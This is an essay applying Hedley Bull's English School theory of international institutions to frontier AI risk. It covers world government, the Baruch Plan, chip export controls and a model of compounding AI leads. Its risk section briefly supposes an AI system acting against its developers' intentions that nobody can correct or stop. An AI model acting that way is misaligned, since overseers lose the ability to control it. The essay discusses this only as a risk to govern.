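# The English School's institutions of international society and the management of AI risk

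## What did Hedley Bull mean by an institution of international society?

The English School is a tradition in international relations whose members study how states keep order among themselves without a government above them. Karmazin (2022), in *Hledání mezinárodního řádu*, a Czech-language survey of the school, traces its origin to the British Committee on the Theory of International Politics, a discussion club that historians, philosophers, lawyers and diplomats formed in 1959. The committee's members took a middle position between realists, who saw world politics as a contest for power, and utopian liberals, who hoped that states would outgrow it.

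Hedley Bull (1932–1985), an Australian scholar and a leading member of the committee, wrote the school's best-known book, *The Anarchical Society* (1977). He used "anarchy" to mean the absence of a government above states, and argued that this absence does not mean disorder. States keep a measure of order through five institutions: the balance of power, international law, diplomacy, great-power management and war. Bull defined an institution as "a set of habits and practices shaped towards the realisation of common goals", in a passage that *The primary institutions of international society* (Buzan 2004) treats as his core statement on the subject. Such an institution need not be an organisation. Diplomacy is an institution, for example, and the United Nations is one of the places where diplomats practise it. Whether such habits could restrain the firms and governments now developing the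 most powerful AI systems depends on what Bull thought the habits were for and how he thought they worked.

### Order and its goals

Bull began with the everyday meaning of "order." Books in a row on a shelf have an order that a heap on the floor lacks, but only in the sense that they form a pattern. Books shelved by author and subject have order in a stronger sense, because the pattern serves the purpose of helping a reader find the one she wants. Bull built his theory on this second sense. A critical reviewer for E-International Relations considers the opening chapters on order the book's only original contribution and the five chapters on institutions heavily derivative of *Power Politics*, an earlier work by Martin Wight, Bull's colleague on the committee.

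Order in social life is a pattern of activity that sustains certain goals. Every society tries to make life to some degree secure against violence, to ensure that people keep their promises, and to keep the possession of things reasonably stable. Bull called these three goals elementary because a group that secured none of them would hardly count as a society, and because people need some of each before they can pursue much else. He did not claim that they must always override other aims.

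Schouenborg (2011), in *A New Institutionalism?*, doubts that these goals are as universal as Bull supposed. He cites a historical study by Andreas Osiander, which found that observers in ancient Greece showed little fear or rejection of war between communities, though they regarded civil war as a grave political problem. Limiting violence between communities may have become urgent only after Europeans had lived through the Thirty Years War, the Napoleonic wars and two world wars, and nuclear weapons made it more urgent still. Schouenborg has similar doubts about property, which he links to the Western liberal tradition, and about the weight Bull gave to formal agreements. These doubts weaken Bull's theory as an account of every society in history, but much less as an account of present international society, whose members all live with the legacy of those wars and weapons.

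Bull defined international order as a pattern of activity that sustains the elementary goals of the society of states. The first goal is to preserve that society against any state that tries to absorb the rest and any other kind of actor that might replace states as the main holders of political authority. The second, which ranks below the first, is the independence of individual states. The third is peace, by which Bull meant that member states are normally not at war, though they may go to war in special circumstances and on accepted principles. The last three are the goals of all social life in international form. States limit violence by reserving its legitimate use to themselves, keep treaties, and stabilise possession by recognising one another's jurisdiction over territory.

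Bull's ranking of these goals matters more than the list itself. He observed that states have repeatedly sacrificed the independence of individual states to preserve the society of states as a whole. Austria, Prussia and Russia, for example, partitioned Poland out of existence in the late eighteenth century and justified it by the balance of power. Peace ranks below independence, since states have held it right to fight for their own independence and against any power that threatens to dominate them all. The coalitions that waged war against Napoleon were therefore defending order in Bull's sense. Readers who expect the theory to offer a programme for peace or for protecting small countries will misread it.

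### System and society

Bull distinguished an international system from an international society. States form a system when they have enough contact that each must take the others' behaviour into account. They form a society when they recognise some common interests and values, regard themselves as bound by common rules, and share in the working of common institutions. A system can exist without a society, but not the other way around.

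Bull's example was Turkey. From the sixteenth century the Ottoman Empire fought European states, traded with them and joined their alliances, so European rulers had to take it into account in their plans. Yet for about three hundred years both sides denied that they had common interests or values and held that agreements between them were not truly binding. The European powers accepted Turkey as a member of their society only in the Treaty of Paris of 1856, which ended the Crimean War, and Bull thought that Turkey perhaps did not gain full equality of rights until the Treaty of Lausanne in 1923.

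Later members of the school have attacked the distinction. According to Karmazin, writers influenced by constructivism (the view that states' interests and identities grow out of their dealings with each other) argued from the early 1990s that relations between states are never free of social expectations. They also had trouble finding a historical case of a pure system. Buzan gave up the concept of an international system in the book from which his chapter on institutions comes, though many in the school did not follow him. The Turkish case rather supports the critics, since a king who makes an alliance with a sultan must expect him to keep it, whatever the theologians on either side say. But the distinction is still useful if it is treated as a matter of degree. Two governments may watch each other's AI laboratories closely and plan around what they see, while accepting hardly any common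 rules about what the laboratories may do.

### From common interests to rules to institutions

Some order can arise by accident, as when several states happen to be equally strong and none can dominate. In Bull's account, lasting order requires a sequence of further steps. States first come to feel a common interest in the elementary goals. They may fear unlimited violence, expect to benefit from restraint if others reciprocate, or hold certain values for their own sake. They then need rules to establish which conduct counts as restraint. These rules may have the standing of law, morality or custom, or they may be unwritten working understandings between rivals.

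Bull sorted these rules into three groups. The constitutional principle identifies the members by making a society of states the accepted form of world politics, rather than, say, a universal empire or a single community of all human beings. Rules of coexistence set the minimum conditions for members to live together, such as respect for one another's sovereignty, limits on the use of force and the duty to keep agreements. Rules of cooperation go beyond that minimum and cover joint aims, for instance in trade. Buzan points out that Bull's five institutions grow out of the rules of coexistence. Sovereignty is surely the most familiar feature of a world of states, but it is not one of the five because it belongs to the constitutional principle.

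Rules do nothing by themselves. Bull listed eight tasks that somebody must perform if rules are to be effective. Inside a country the government performs most of them. Between countries the states must do so themselves:

- **Making.** States make rules by consenting to them, in treaties or through custom.
- **Communicating.** They make the rules known in official statements, and also by conduct that shows which rules they accept.
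- **Administering.** They carry out whatever follow-up a rule requires, or hand the work to an organisation that answers to them.
- **Interpreting.** Each state judges for itself what a rule demands, and unless the parties agree to go to a court, their readings may stay opposed.
- **Enforcing.** A state that believes itself wronged resorts to self-help, which can include force.
- **Legitimising.** States try to persuade others that a rule deserves respect in its own right, often by seeking the endorsement of an international assembly.
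- **Adapting.** With no legislature to repeal an outdated rule, states withdraw their consent from it, sometimes by openly ignoring it, and give their consent to another.
- **Protecting.** States look after the conditions under which rules can operate at all: they preserve a general balance of power, contain quarrels over ideology and interest, and limit armaments.

Protecting the rules differs from the other functions. International law does not prescribe it, and Bull conceded that states sometimes break the law in doing it, as when a government goes to war to stop a rival from becoming too strong. A practice can therefore sustain the rules in general even when the states engaged in it break one of them.

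The institutions are the settled ways in which states work together on these tasks. The balance of power is a situation in which no single power is strong enough to dictate to the others. International law is the body of rules that states accept as legally binding in their relations. Diplomacy is the conduct of those relations by official agents and peaceful means. In great-power management, the strongest states claim special rights and accept special duties for keeping order. War is organised violence between political units. Although states have used it to destroy order, Bull included it because they have also used it to enforce rules and to check would-be conquerors.

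None of the five institutions is a central authority. States remain the actors, and Bull even called them the principal institutions of their society, though he never developed the idea. Buzan rejects it, arguing that institutions embody shared principles or practices and that actors cannot be institutions.

### Primary and secondary institutions

The word "institution" caused confusion from the start because regime theorists, a separate group of scholars, used it for bodies and agreements that states design. Buzan proposed calling Bull's kind primary institutions and the designed kind secondary institutions. Primary institutions are durable practices that evolved more than they were planned, and they rest on values that the members of international society share. Secondary institutions include the United Nations, NATO, the World Trade Organization and climate change treaties.

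Besides being deeper, primary institutions are constitutive, which means that they define what the players are and which moves are legitimate. The rules of chess, for example, create the game rather than regulate an existing activity. Without them there would be no bishops and no checkmate. Buzan also draws on the philosopher John Searle, whose standard example is paper money. A banknote has almost no value as an object and works only because people collectively accept it. Each payment renews that acceptance. Similarly, states sustain embassies and treaties by using them, and can let them decay.

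Buzan acknowledges that the analogy with chess breaks down in one respect, because states, unlike chess pieces, can reinterpret the rules as they play. Sovereignty has survived for centuries, but the conduct it permits has changed a good deal. Colonialism once defined a whole class of political units, then lost its standing altogether. Primary institutions rise, evolve and decline, usually over more than a human lifetime, and one has to distinguish a change within an institution from its disappearance.

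Under this scheme, a treaty on AI or an agency that inspected data centres would be a secondary institution. It would depend on established practices of diplomacy and law, though Buzan accepts that enough secondary institutions can eventually change those deeper practices. He also concedes that the English School has concentrated on political and military affairs and left technology largely to regime theorists, so its writers offer little direct guidance on AI.

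### How does a practice get on the list?

Bull gave the five institutions the central third of his book but, as Buzan complains, never set out criteria for including or excluding a practice. Nor did he explain why his list differed from Wight's, which at one point consisted of diplomacy, alliances, guarantees, war and neutrality. Buzan compared the lists of six writers in the tradition. Only diplomacy and international law appear on all six. Sovereignty is on every list except Bull's, and great-power management is only on Bull's. Several later candidates, including nationalism, the market and care for the environment, are missing from most or all of the lists. A critic could fairly suspect that each writer listed whatever seemed important at the time.

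Kalevi Holsti, one of the six, tried to separate foundational institutions, which define the actors and their basic principles, from procedural ones, which regulate dealings between existing actors. He classed war and trade as procedural. Buzan replied that the distinction fails because both have reshaped states themselves. He proposed instead that some "master" institutions contain or generate others. Schouenborg finds the principle behind this nesting unclear, and Buzan's own tables support the criticism. Great-power management derives from the balance of power in his table for the modern era, but the order is reversed in his table for the present day.

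Buzan and Schouenborg therefore both asked what function each practice serves. Buzan listed five functions: deciding on membership, authoritative communication, limiting force, allocating property rights and upholding agreements. Schouenborg thought that most of these were tailored to modern Europe, and instead proposed legitimacy and membership, regulating conflicts, trade, authoritative communication and international organisation. Bull's five institutions fit into the two schemes as follows.

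| Bull's institution | Place in Buzan's nesting (modern era / present day) | Function for Buzan | Function for Schouenborg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balance of power | master / derivative | limiting force | regulating conflicts |
| International law | derivative / derivative | upholding agreements | no category of its own; a standard of legitimacy, or a feature of other institutions |
| Diplomacy | master / master | authoritative communication | authoritative communication |
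| Great-power management | derivative / master | limiting force | regulating conflicts |
| War | derivative / derivative | limiting force | regulating conflicts |

Sorting institutions by function makes it easier to compare one period with another, which was Schouenborg's aim. It does not fully answer the original complaint, because the categories only sort institutions that have already been identified. Schouenborg acknowledges that they are a filing system and explain nothing. He also keeps Buzan's definition of a primary institution, so the test for what counts as one is as broad as before.

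In *Returning to Hedley Bull*, Basu-Mellish (2023) would define primary institutions by necessity, as the minimum institutional requirements for international order, while allowing that different periods and regions may meet those requirements in different ways. This is closer to Bull's own reasoning from goals, and it gives a reason to exclude some practices. It also requires judging what would have happened without a practice, and historians will disagree about that. War is the obvious difficult case. Holsti thinks that it has decayed as an institution, and James Mayall, another of the six writers, remarks that in the twentieth century people came to see it as the breakdown of international society.

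The English School still has no agreed test for what counts as an institution, but its scholars disagree mostly about which institutions to add and how to rank them. All five of Bull's institutions remain in Buzan's and Schouenborg's schemes, although international law is placed differently, and that is enough to justify starting from them. A claim that a newer practice is also an institution needs its own argument.

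### Explanation and defence

Bull warned readers not to take his account as approval. War or the privileges of the great powers could help to sustain order and still be unjust, or do more harm than the order was worth. He regarded order as one value among several and devoted a chapter to its conflicts with justice. He also denied that he was offering a structural-functionalist theory, which would explain practices by society's need for them. Schouenborg is unconvinced, because Bull had just argued that five institutions sustain the elementary goals of social life.

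The warning against reading approval into the book is also somewhat too strong. Late in the book, Bull described his own argument as "an implicit defence of the states system", a phrase that *Bull's Political Vision* (2017) quotes in its reassessment forty years on. He was probably defending the system as a whole, for want of a better one, without endorsing each of its parts. He also meant the defence to be provisional. As *Bull's Political Vision* points out, he repeatedly limited his judgement to "the present time", so we need not assume that he would repeat it today.

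### Frontier AI and its risks

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. These systems can write, program, carry out research and operate other software. A few private companies build them, mainly in the United States (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI) and China (DeepSeek and Alibaba, among others). Loss of control is the risk that such a system acts against its developers' intentions and they cannot correct or stop it. Misuse is the risk that people use a working system to cause harm, for example to break into computer networks or help make a biological weapon. Domination is the risk that the state or firm with the best AI gains enough of an advantage to dictate to everyone else. Misuse mainly affects the limits to violence. Domination, and loss of control if it were severe enough, would threaten the survival of a society of states, which Bull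 ranked highest.

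## Does dangerous AI call for a world sovereign?

One view is that habits and unwritten understandings are too weak to deal with dangers that could end the society of states, and that the world therefore needs a government. This reasoning goes back to Thomas Hobbes (1588–1679), the English philosopher who argued in *Leviathan* (1651) that people without a government would live in a permanent state of war. Bull answered Hobbes more than once, and his answer depends partly on how hard it is to destroy a state.

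### The argument from Hobbes

Applied to AI, the argument runs as follows:

1. States have no common superior, so each must provide for its own safety.
2. No state can rely on a rival's promise to hold back, because nobody will punish the rival for breaking it.
3. Once a technology is dangerous enough, a single failure to hold back is fatal to everyone.
4. Therefore one authority, strong enough to compel all the rivals, must control the technology.

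The first two premises come from chapter 13 of *Leviathan*, where Hobbes described kings facing one another like gladiators, with weapons pointed and eyes fixed. He named three motives for conflict: gain, fear and glory. Bull (1981), in *Hobbes and the International Anarchy*, treats fear as the main one, meaning a rational expectation of future insecurity. Fear leads each state to seek superior power, which two rivals cannot both have. For Hobbes, these rivals have read each other correctly, whereas modern critics of arms races usually hope that rivals have misread each other and can be talked out of it. If Hobbes is right, better communication between Washington and Beijing would not end a race for the best AI.

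The third premise is more recent. In "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and nobody knows how to put a ball back. Bostrom hypothesised that if technological development continues, the devastation of civilisation will at some point become extremely likely unless humanity leaves what he called the semi-anarchic default condition. In that condition, states have a limited capacity for preventive policing, the world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would use any weapon they could get. He defined devastation as harm at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a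 fall of more than half in world output lasting over a decade. Such harm need not kill everyone, so premise 3 is stronger than Bostrom needed.

Three of Bostrom's types of vulnerability roughly match the risks from AI. Misuse resembles his "easy nukes", a means of mass destruction that small groups can make. The race for domination resembles his "safe first strike", in which powerful actors gain by moving first. Loss of control is closest to his case of a technology with a hidden danger that its developers set off by accident.

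Neither philosopher drew exactly this conclusion. Bostrom thought his hypothesis gave some reason to favour much stronger policing and global governance, but that this had to be weighed against the dangers of both. A world state is only one form such governance might take. Hobbes, as Bull points out, never proposed a covenant among sovereigns. He thought states could live with anarchy because each of them, while armed against the others, protected its own subjects' work, whereas people without a government have no such protection.

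### Bull's reply

In *Society and Anarchy in International Relations*, which he had read to the British Committee in July 1961, Bull (1966) attacked reasoning from persons to states, which he called the domestic analogy. He first accepted the analogy but denied that it leads to Hobbes's conclusion. John Locke had imagined a society without a government in which people enforce the rules themselves, and anthropologists had since studied real ones. In some of these, private force, such as a joint pursuit of an offender, is part of how the society works. States' disposition to fight therefore does not prove that they have no society.

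Second, Bull dropped the analogy, because states differ from persons in ways that make anarchy more bearable for them. His 1966 essay lists four differences: trade and industry can flourish under international anarchy, states are less vulnerable to violent attack than individuals, they are not equally vulnerable, and they are far more self-sufficient economically.

The second and third differences matter most here. Hobbes built his theory on the observation that the weakest person can kill the strongest, so nobody is ever safe. Bull answered with Spinoza and Clausewitz. Spinoza noted that every individual must sleep, falls ill and grows old, while a commonwealth can keep up a defence that depends on no single member. According to Clausewitz, war is always a succession of blows rather than a single instantaneous one, and each blow gives the parties a chance to reconsider. Even a defeated state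 may recover. Great powers are also harder to hurt than small ones, and Bull considered this uneven insecurity a basic condition of the order that states have developed.

He also found a contradiction in the case for a universal state, which he illustrated with Immanuel Kant's *Perpetual Peace*. States in Hobbes's condition could not make and keep the contract that would create a government over them, and states that could keep it would have less need of it, because their condition would be milder than Hobbes supposed. Kant expected republican government to solve this by making states better at cooperating, but that is a slow remedy for a technology that changes every few months.

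A world sovereign could also arise by conquest, which needs no contract. Bull noticed that Hobbes gives no good reason to resist a conqueror who has become strong enough to protect everybody. Applied to AI, this is an argument for submitting to whichever state or firm wins the race. The premises meant to justify a common authority support domination better than agreement.

### Could AI destroy a state at a stroke?

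Bull saw that nuclear weapons threatened his premise that states are less vulnerable to one another than individuals are. A nuclear war might be the single blow that Clausewitz had ruled out, and might kill a whole people along with its state. If enough states acquired the weapons, they might become as vulnerable to one another as Hobbes's individuals. Bull replied first that nuclear weapons had not yet made states equally vulnerable. He also replied that fear of death had kept the nuclear powers in the posture of gladiators rather than driving them towards a world government, and that many people thought the peace safer for it. This second reply shows that states did not want a sovereign, but it does not show that they did not need one.

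How AI affects the premise depends on the risk. Most misuse fits Bull's picture of successive blows, because a government can restore a computer network after an attack and would have some time to act even in an engineered pandemic. Domination by one state would make that state safer, though it might leave a weak state more exposed than ever. States would then be less equal in their vulnerability, so domination would not reproduce the condition that Hobbes described.

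Loss of control is the hard case for managing AI without a world sovereign. If it were severe, it could harm strong and weak states alike, and they might have no chance to recover. Bull's claim that states are hard to destroy offers little reassurance against such a danger. Deterrence would also work badly, since a government can threaten a rival's leaders but cannot deter an accident in a laboratory whose staff believe their system is safe. But the shared danger also gives rivals a common interest. Bull observed that people form commonwealths partly to resist outsiders, and that mankind as a whole has never united because it has no external enemy. An AI system beyond anyone's control would come close to being such an enemy, though governments would have to take the threat seriously before it appeared. The case for a sovereign largely depends on how likely severe loss of control is, which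 remains in dispute.

### What a world government would risk

Even if the danger from AI is real, it justifies a world sovereign only if it is greater than the danger of having one. Bull's 1966 essay describes a universal state as one way of managing violence, no more able to abolish it than the system of separate states is. War between countries would become civil war, which Hobbes himself apparently thought was worse. Bull thought it reasonable to prefer the dangers of many sovereigns to those of "the attempt to contain disparate communities within the framework of a single government".

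In *The Anarchical Society*, Bull added the classic objection from liberty that if a world government became tyrannical, its victims would have no other country to flee to. Hoffmann (1986), in *Hedley Bull and His Contribution to International Relations*, credits the book with decisively disposing of the idea of world government. That seems too strong, because Bull was comparing dangers as they stood when he wrote, and the comparison could come out differently if one of them grew.

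AI strengthens both the case for a world sovereign and the case against it. An authority able to stop every dangerous project would need expert staff, a great deal of computing power and probably advanced AI of its own. It might end up as the only body with such systems, and every major power would want to control it or at least keep a rival from doing so. Bull similarly argued that after total disarmament states would still keep forces for internal security, and those forces would then matter in relations between states.

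### The Baruch Plan

In 1946 the United States proposed something close to a world sovereign for a single technology. A committee led by Dean Acheson, the under-secretary of state, and a board of consultants under David Lilienthal had concluded in March that inspection alone could not keep atomic energy peaceful. Civilian and military programmes use the same materials and many of the same facilities, so inspectors would have to judge what a government intended. The consultants wanted an international authority to own the uranium and run the dangerous plants. Any enrichment plant under national control would then be a breach, without anyone having to prove a motive.

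Bernard Baruch, a financier President Truman had chosen as his representative, presented the plan to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June 1946. He added penalties for violators and insisted that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto these penalties. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had, but only after the control system was working.

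Five days later Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet representative, proposed the opposite order. States would first ban the weapons and destroy existing ones, then work out supervision. He also refused to give up the veto. On 30 December the commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan went no further without Soviet consent, and in August 1949 the Soviet Union tested its own bomb.

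Either sequence would have required one side to trust the other in the meantime. Either the Soviet government would have had to open its territory to an authority in which it expected to be outvoted, while the Americans still had bombs, or the Americans would have had to disarm in return for a promise. This is very nearly the contradiction Bull described, since the mistrust that made an authority attractive also stopped the rivals from creating it. The case is an imperfect test, because Stalin was already building a bomb and may have wanted one on any terms. But a similar plan for AI would face a further obstacle. In 1946 one government owned the nuclear technology and could offer to hand it over. Private firms in two rival countries now own the AI technology, and a trained model, unlike a uranium mine, is a file that someone can copy.

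A world sovereign is therefore a poor plan for the next few years, even if severe loss of control would justify one in principle. That leaves states with the practices they already have.

### What the English School has written about AI

The school's neglect of technology has largely extended to AI. Bode (2024), in *AI Technologies and International Relations*, reviewed research on AI across the discipline and found four main themes: the balance of power, disinformation, governance and ethics. Work on the balance of power relies mostly on established concepts from realism and strategic studies.

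Ndzendze and Marwala (2023) devote an eight-page chapter of *Artificial Intelligence and International Relations Theories* to the English School. They use Bull's distinction between system and society to explain why states are gathering into "AI communities", with the United States drawing its allies together, China and Russia building their own spheres, and many other countries in between. They expect a world divided along lines of identity. Their most useful conclusion is that technology firms are a major challenge for the school, because states have come to depend on them and the firms can play states off against each other. The chapter is mainly about data, apps and trade, and does not cover whether Bull's institutions could slow the development of a dangerous system.

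Iskandar, Rasyida and Pradana (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in International Society*, also complain that few studies connect AI to the field's core theories. They reviewed academic and policy documents from 2019 to 2024 through Martin Wight's three traditions of thought, which stress conflict between states (realism), rules and institutions (rationalism) and the moral unity of mankind (revolutionism). They conclude that AI strengthens states, widens the gap between rich and poor ones and blurs jurisdictions, and that governance must become more adaptive and collaborative. These conclusions seem right, but they don't identify which institution a government should rely on.

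### Four questions and three failures

Bull's eight tasks, from making rules to protecting the conditions in which they work, supply a more exact test. They yield four questions to put to each institution:

1. Do the states that matter see restraint as in their interest? States make, legitimise and adapt rules by consent, and the few with the most advanced AI can empty a rule of meaning by staying out. The Baruch Plan failed here.
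2. Can other states detect a breach? They cannot interpret or administer a rule unless they know what a rival is doing.
3. Can they respond before the harm is irreversible? Enforcement by self-help takes time, which Bull could count on because wars came as a succession of blows.
4. Does the institution reach those who decide on development? Bull wrote about rules for states. A rule on AI has to be communicated to firms as well, and somebody has to apply it to them.

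An institution can fail in three ways. One is to be *bypassed*, which happens when a dangerous technology is developed outside its reach. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, under which most states agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons, and all three built them. A treaty that covered only military AI would be bypassed in the same way if a private company trained an equally dangerous system for commercial use.

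It is *defied* when a party knowingly breaks its rules. The Soviet Union helped create the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and then secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in history. The equivalent for AI would be a government that accepted a limit on training and then exceeded it in a hidden data centre.

An institution is *turned* when it drives the development it was meant to restrain. In January 1950, five months after the first Soviet atomic test, Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb to go ahead, largely because he feared the Soviet Union would get it first. He was trying to preserve a balance of power, and the attempt produced a far more destructive weapon. A government that speeds up its AI programme because it fears a rival's lead reasons the same way.

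## Can a balance of power survive an AI lead that compounds?

A growing lead in AI would threaten the balance of power more directly than any other of Bull's five institutions. A lead compounds when the leader's AI speeds up the leader's AI research. If that went on long enough, one state might be able to dictate to all the others, and Bull doubted that his other institutions could work for long under such a state. A balance can survive a lead that stays the same relative size, and the evidence up to late 2026 fits that kind of lead better than a runaway one. But the evidence is thin, and a few companies hold the most important data privately. Even if the balance survived, that alone would not make AI safer.

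### How far ahead is too far?

In *The Balance of Power and International Order*, a chapter of *The Anarchical Society*, Bull (1977) defined a balance of power as one in which no power can "lay down the law to the others". He took this definition from Emmerich de Vattel, an eighteenth-century Swiss jurist and diplomat. In Vattel's original French, a power upsets the balance only if it predominates absolutely (*absolument*). A state can therefore be well ahead of the rest without upsetting the balance, as long as the rest can still refuse its demands.

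How large a lead a balance of power can survive depends on the number of great powers. Little (2007), in *The Balance of Power in International Relations*, explains that Bull required rough parity when there are only two. When there are several, even gross inequalities need not make the strongest preponderant, presumably because the others can combine against it. Firms in the United States and China build nearly all frontier AI, so the requirement of rough parity would apply if power depended on AI alone.

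Bull compared international politics to a game played on "many chessboards". During the Cold War the Soviet Union was one of two main players on the nuclear board, while Japan counted for more in trade and investment. He added that a strong position on one board helps on the others, so it still makes sense to speak of overall power. A lead in AI therefore endangers the balance of power to the extent that the leader can turn it into military and economic power.

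Bull also distinguished general balances, which cover all the great powers, from local ones, which cover a region where one great power may predominate. An objective balance is the actual distribution of power, and a subjective balance is what governments believe that distribution to be. Bull thought a balance was fragile unless the two roughly matched.

A balance of power is fortuitous if nobody intended it, as when two powers both bent on domination are deadlocked, and contrived if at least one power follows a policy of keeping the other from becoming preponderant. Bull expected only contrived balances to last. The present closeness of American and Chinese AI looks largely fortuitous, since each government wants to be ahead and neither has a policy of keeping the two level.

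In its fullest form, a contrived balance involves self-restraint as well as restraint of others. Little calls the restraint of others the adversarial side of the balance and mutual self-restraint the associational side. He notes that Bull, in his formal account, says much more about the adversarial side. AI policy has so far also emphasized restraining others.

### What the balance is for

Bull credited the balance of power with three functions. The general balance has prevented any conqueror from turning the system of states into a universal empire. Local balances have protected weaker states from being absorbed or dominated by a strong neighbour. Both kinds have also allowed the other institutions of international society to operate. International law is the clearest example, because its basic rules on sovereignty, non-intervention and the immunity of diplomats depend on reciprocity. A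 state without an equal could ignore them and suffer little in return.

A large lead in AI would probably first damage the second function, protecting states from domination. A small country might come to depend on a foreign supplier for the systems that run its hospitals and defend its networks, and the supplier's government could then threaten to cut off access. That would be domination even if no empire had formed and the great powers still balanced one another.

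Bull presented the balance as the foundation of the other four institutions. Richard Little shows that, in Bull's own analysis, the balance also depends on them. A government can balance only against changes it knows about, and in eighteenth-century Europe governments learned of these through reports from their permanent embassies. Law defines what counts as a member's independence, which the balance is meant to preserve. Governments therefore can't secure a balance in AI first and leave diplomacy and rules until later. Without some way to learn what the other side has built, they would have to guess what to balance against.

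### How states balance in AI

States have traditionally balanced power by arming and finding allies. In AI, they can also spread the technology so that nobody has it alone, or deny a rival the means of making it.

China has responded to American restrictions mainly by building up at home. According to The Decoder's *U.S. blocks Nvidia's downsized AI chip*, Beijing has told Chinese companies to avoid hardware from Nvidia, the American firm that designs the leading AI chips, and it subsidises electricity for data centres so that firms can afford to run less efficient domestic chips. The American build-up relies mostly on private investment and has met local opposition, which led developers to cancel at least 20 data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. This fits Bull's view, which follows Hobbes, that governments do not simply maximise their power abroad because they have to satisfy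 people at home.

Allies can add their armies together, but several mediocre AI models do not add up to an excellent one. Allies can still pool money, electricity, chips and expertise, as European governments already do for supercomputers through a joint undertaking founded in 2018. If such a group built its own frontier systems, there would be more than two AI powers, and on Bull's reasoning the balance could then tolerate greater inequality. At present, the American alliances matter more for what allies withhold than for what they pool, because Dutch and Japanese firms make machines that are essential for manufacturing the most advanced chips.

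**Open release and copying.** The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters, so anyone with enough hardware can run and modify it. Other firms can also distill a closed model, which means training their own model on its answers. Both methods let a follower catch up for much less than the leader spent. But they also help people who want to misuse the model, and a developer cannot recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. Open release therefore reduces the risk of domination but increases the risk of misuse. Its future is also uncertain. Singh reports in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* that Chinese developers fear an American ban on their open models.

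The United States has practised a form of denial since October 2022 by restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China. Sabotaging a rival's data centres would be a harsher form, close to an act of war.

### Chip controls in late 2026

In November 2025 the White House blocked sales to China of the B30A, a weakened version of Nvidia's then newest design. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had estimated that it would be more than twice as powerful as the best chip from Huawei, Nvidia's main Chinese rival. A month later the government changed course and approved sales of an older but capable chip, the H200, to selected Chinese customers. Each chip had to pass through the United States for inspection and incurred a 25 per cent duty. Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* attributes the reversal to a worry that strict denial was speeding up China's efforts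 to make its own chips. Officials hoped to slow those efforts by selling China good chips while withholding the best.

On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department tightened export controls again. Chinese companies had been renting time on advanced chips in Southeast Asian data centres, which the rules did not cover because no chip entered China. According to ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access to American AI* (2026), the new rule requires overseas data centres that serve companies in China, Russia, Iran or Cuba to identify their end users. It also adds licensing requirements for chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Reports differ on whether the rule took effect immediately or on 19 November.

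Before the rule, the Institute for Progress estimated that remote access could supply a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027. If that is roughly right, the older controls were being bypassed on a large scale. There are also signs that some companies violated them. American authorities suspect Megaspeed, a data-centre company based in Singapore, of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, claims that four Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, built their latest models on chips that the United States bars from export to China. His claim so far rests only on his own research, which he published on social media.

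In Bull's sense, a state that is behind is balancing when it denies the leader the means to get further ahead. The United States is ahead, so when it holds China back it protects its own lead, and the adversarial practice serves primacy rather than balance. American officials could answer that they are stopping China from becoming preponderant in future, and that a government that cannot be voted out would abuse preponderance more. That may be true, but it is a judgement about which state should lead, and it cannot justify the controls to other states unless they accept it. On the definition that Bull took from Vattel, the controls help to preserve a balance only while they leave China able to refuse American demands.

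### A rival four months behind

Whether a small lead can grow into preponderance is partly a question of arithmetic. Let A be the capability of the leader's AI, and suppose that it grows according to

dA/dt = kA^p

where t is time, k is a constant and p measures feedback. When capability rises by 1 per cent, the speed of further progress rises by p per cent. Suppose also that a rival follows exactly the same path, four months behind.

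If p = 1, capability doubles at regular intervals. With a doubling time of four months, the leader is always one doubling ahead, so it has twice the rival's capability today and will still have twice as much in ten years.

If p is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last. For p = 1/2, one such path is A = (1 + t/24)², with t in months. The leader starts at 1 and the rival at 0.69, a ratio of 1.44. After 24 months they stand at 4 and 3.36. The difference between them has roughly doubled, from 0.31 to 0.64, but the ratio has fallen to 1.19.

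If p is above 1, each doubling is quicker than the last. One example with p = 2 is A = 1/(1 − t/24). The ratio of leader to rival is then 1 + 4/(24 − t), which starts at 1.17 and reaches 2 in month 20 and 5 in month 23. In month 24 the formula gives the leader infinite capability, which is impossible, so something the equation leaves out would have to slow growth before then.

| Month | Leader ÷ rival, p = 1/2 | Leader ÷ rival, p = 1 | Leader ÷ rival, p = 2 |
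|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.44 | 2 | 1.17 |
| 12 | 1.27 | 2 | 1.33 |
| 20 | 1.21 | 2 | 2 |
| 23 | 1.19 | 2 | 5 |

The accelerating lead is the smallest of the three at the start, and after a year the leader is still only a third more capable than its rival. A government that waited until the leader was twice as capable would have four months left before the formula broke down. Past balancing coalitions usually had years to form. Napoleon dominated much of Europe for most of a decade before a coalition defeated him.

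### Capability is not yet power

The equation describes what AI systems can do in a laboratory, but what a state can do to other states also depends on several other factors.

AI capability has no natural unit of measurement, so a ratio of 2 or 5 has no fixed meaning. Squaring the measure turns a ratio of 2 into 4. It also changes p, from 2 to 1.5 or from 0.5 to 0.75, but never moves it from one side of 1 to the other. Whether the lead is widening or narrowing is therefore more informative than its size.

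Power also takes time to build. Better AI might design a better drone within days, but a factory still has to make thousands of them and an army has to learn to use them. Some contests are also hard to win with AI alone. Bull treated nuclear deterrence separately from the balance of power because two sides can deter each other with very unequal arsenals. A nuclear-armed state with second-rate AI could still refuse many demands, unless AI helped its rival find its missiles or disable its command systems.

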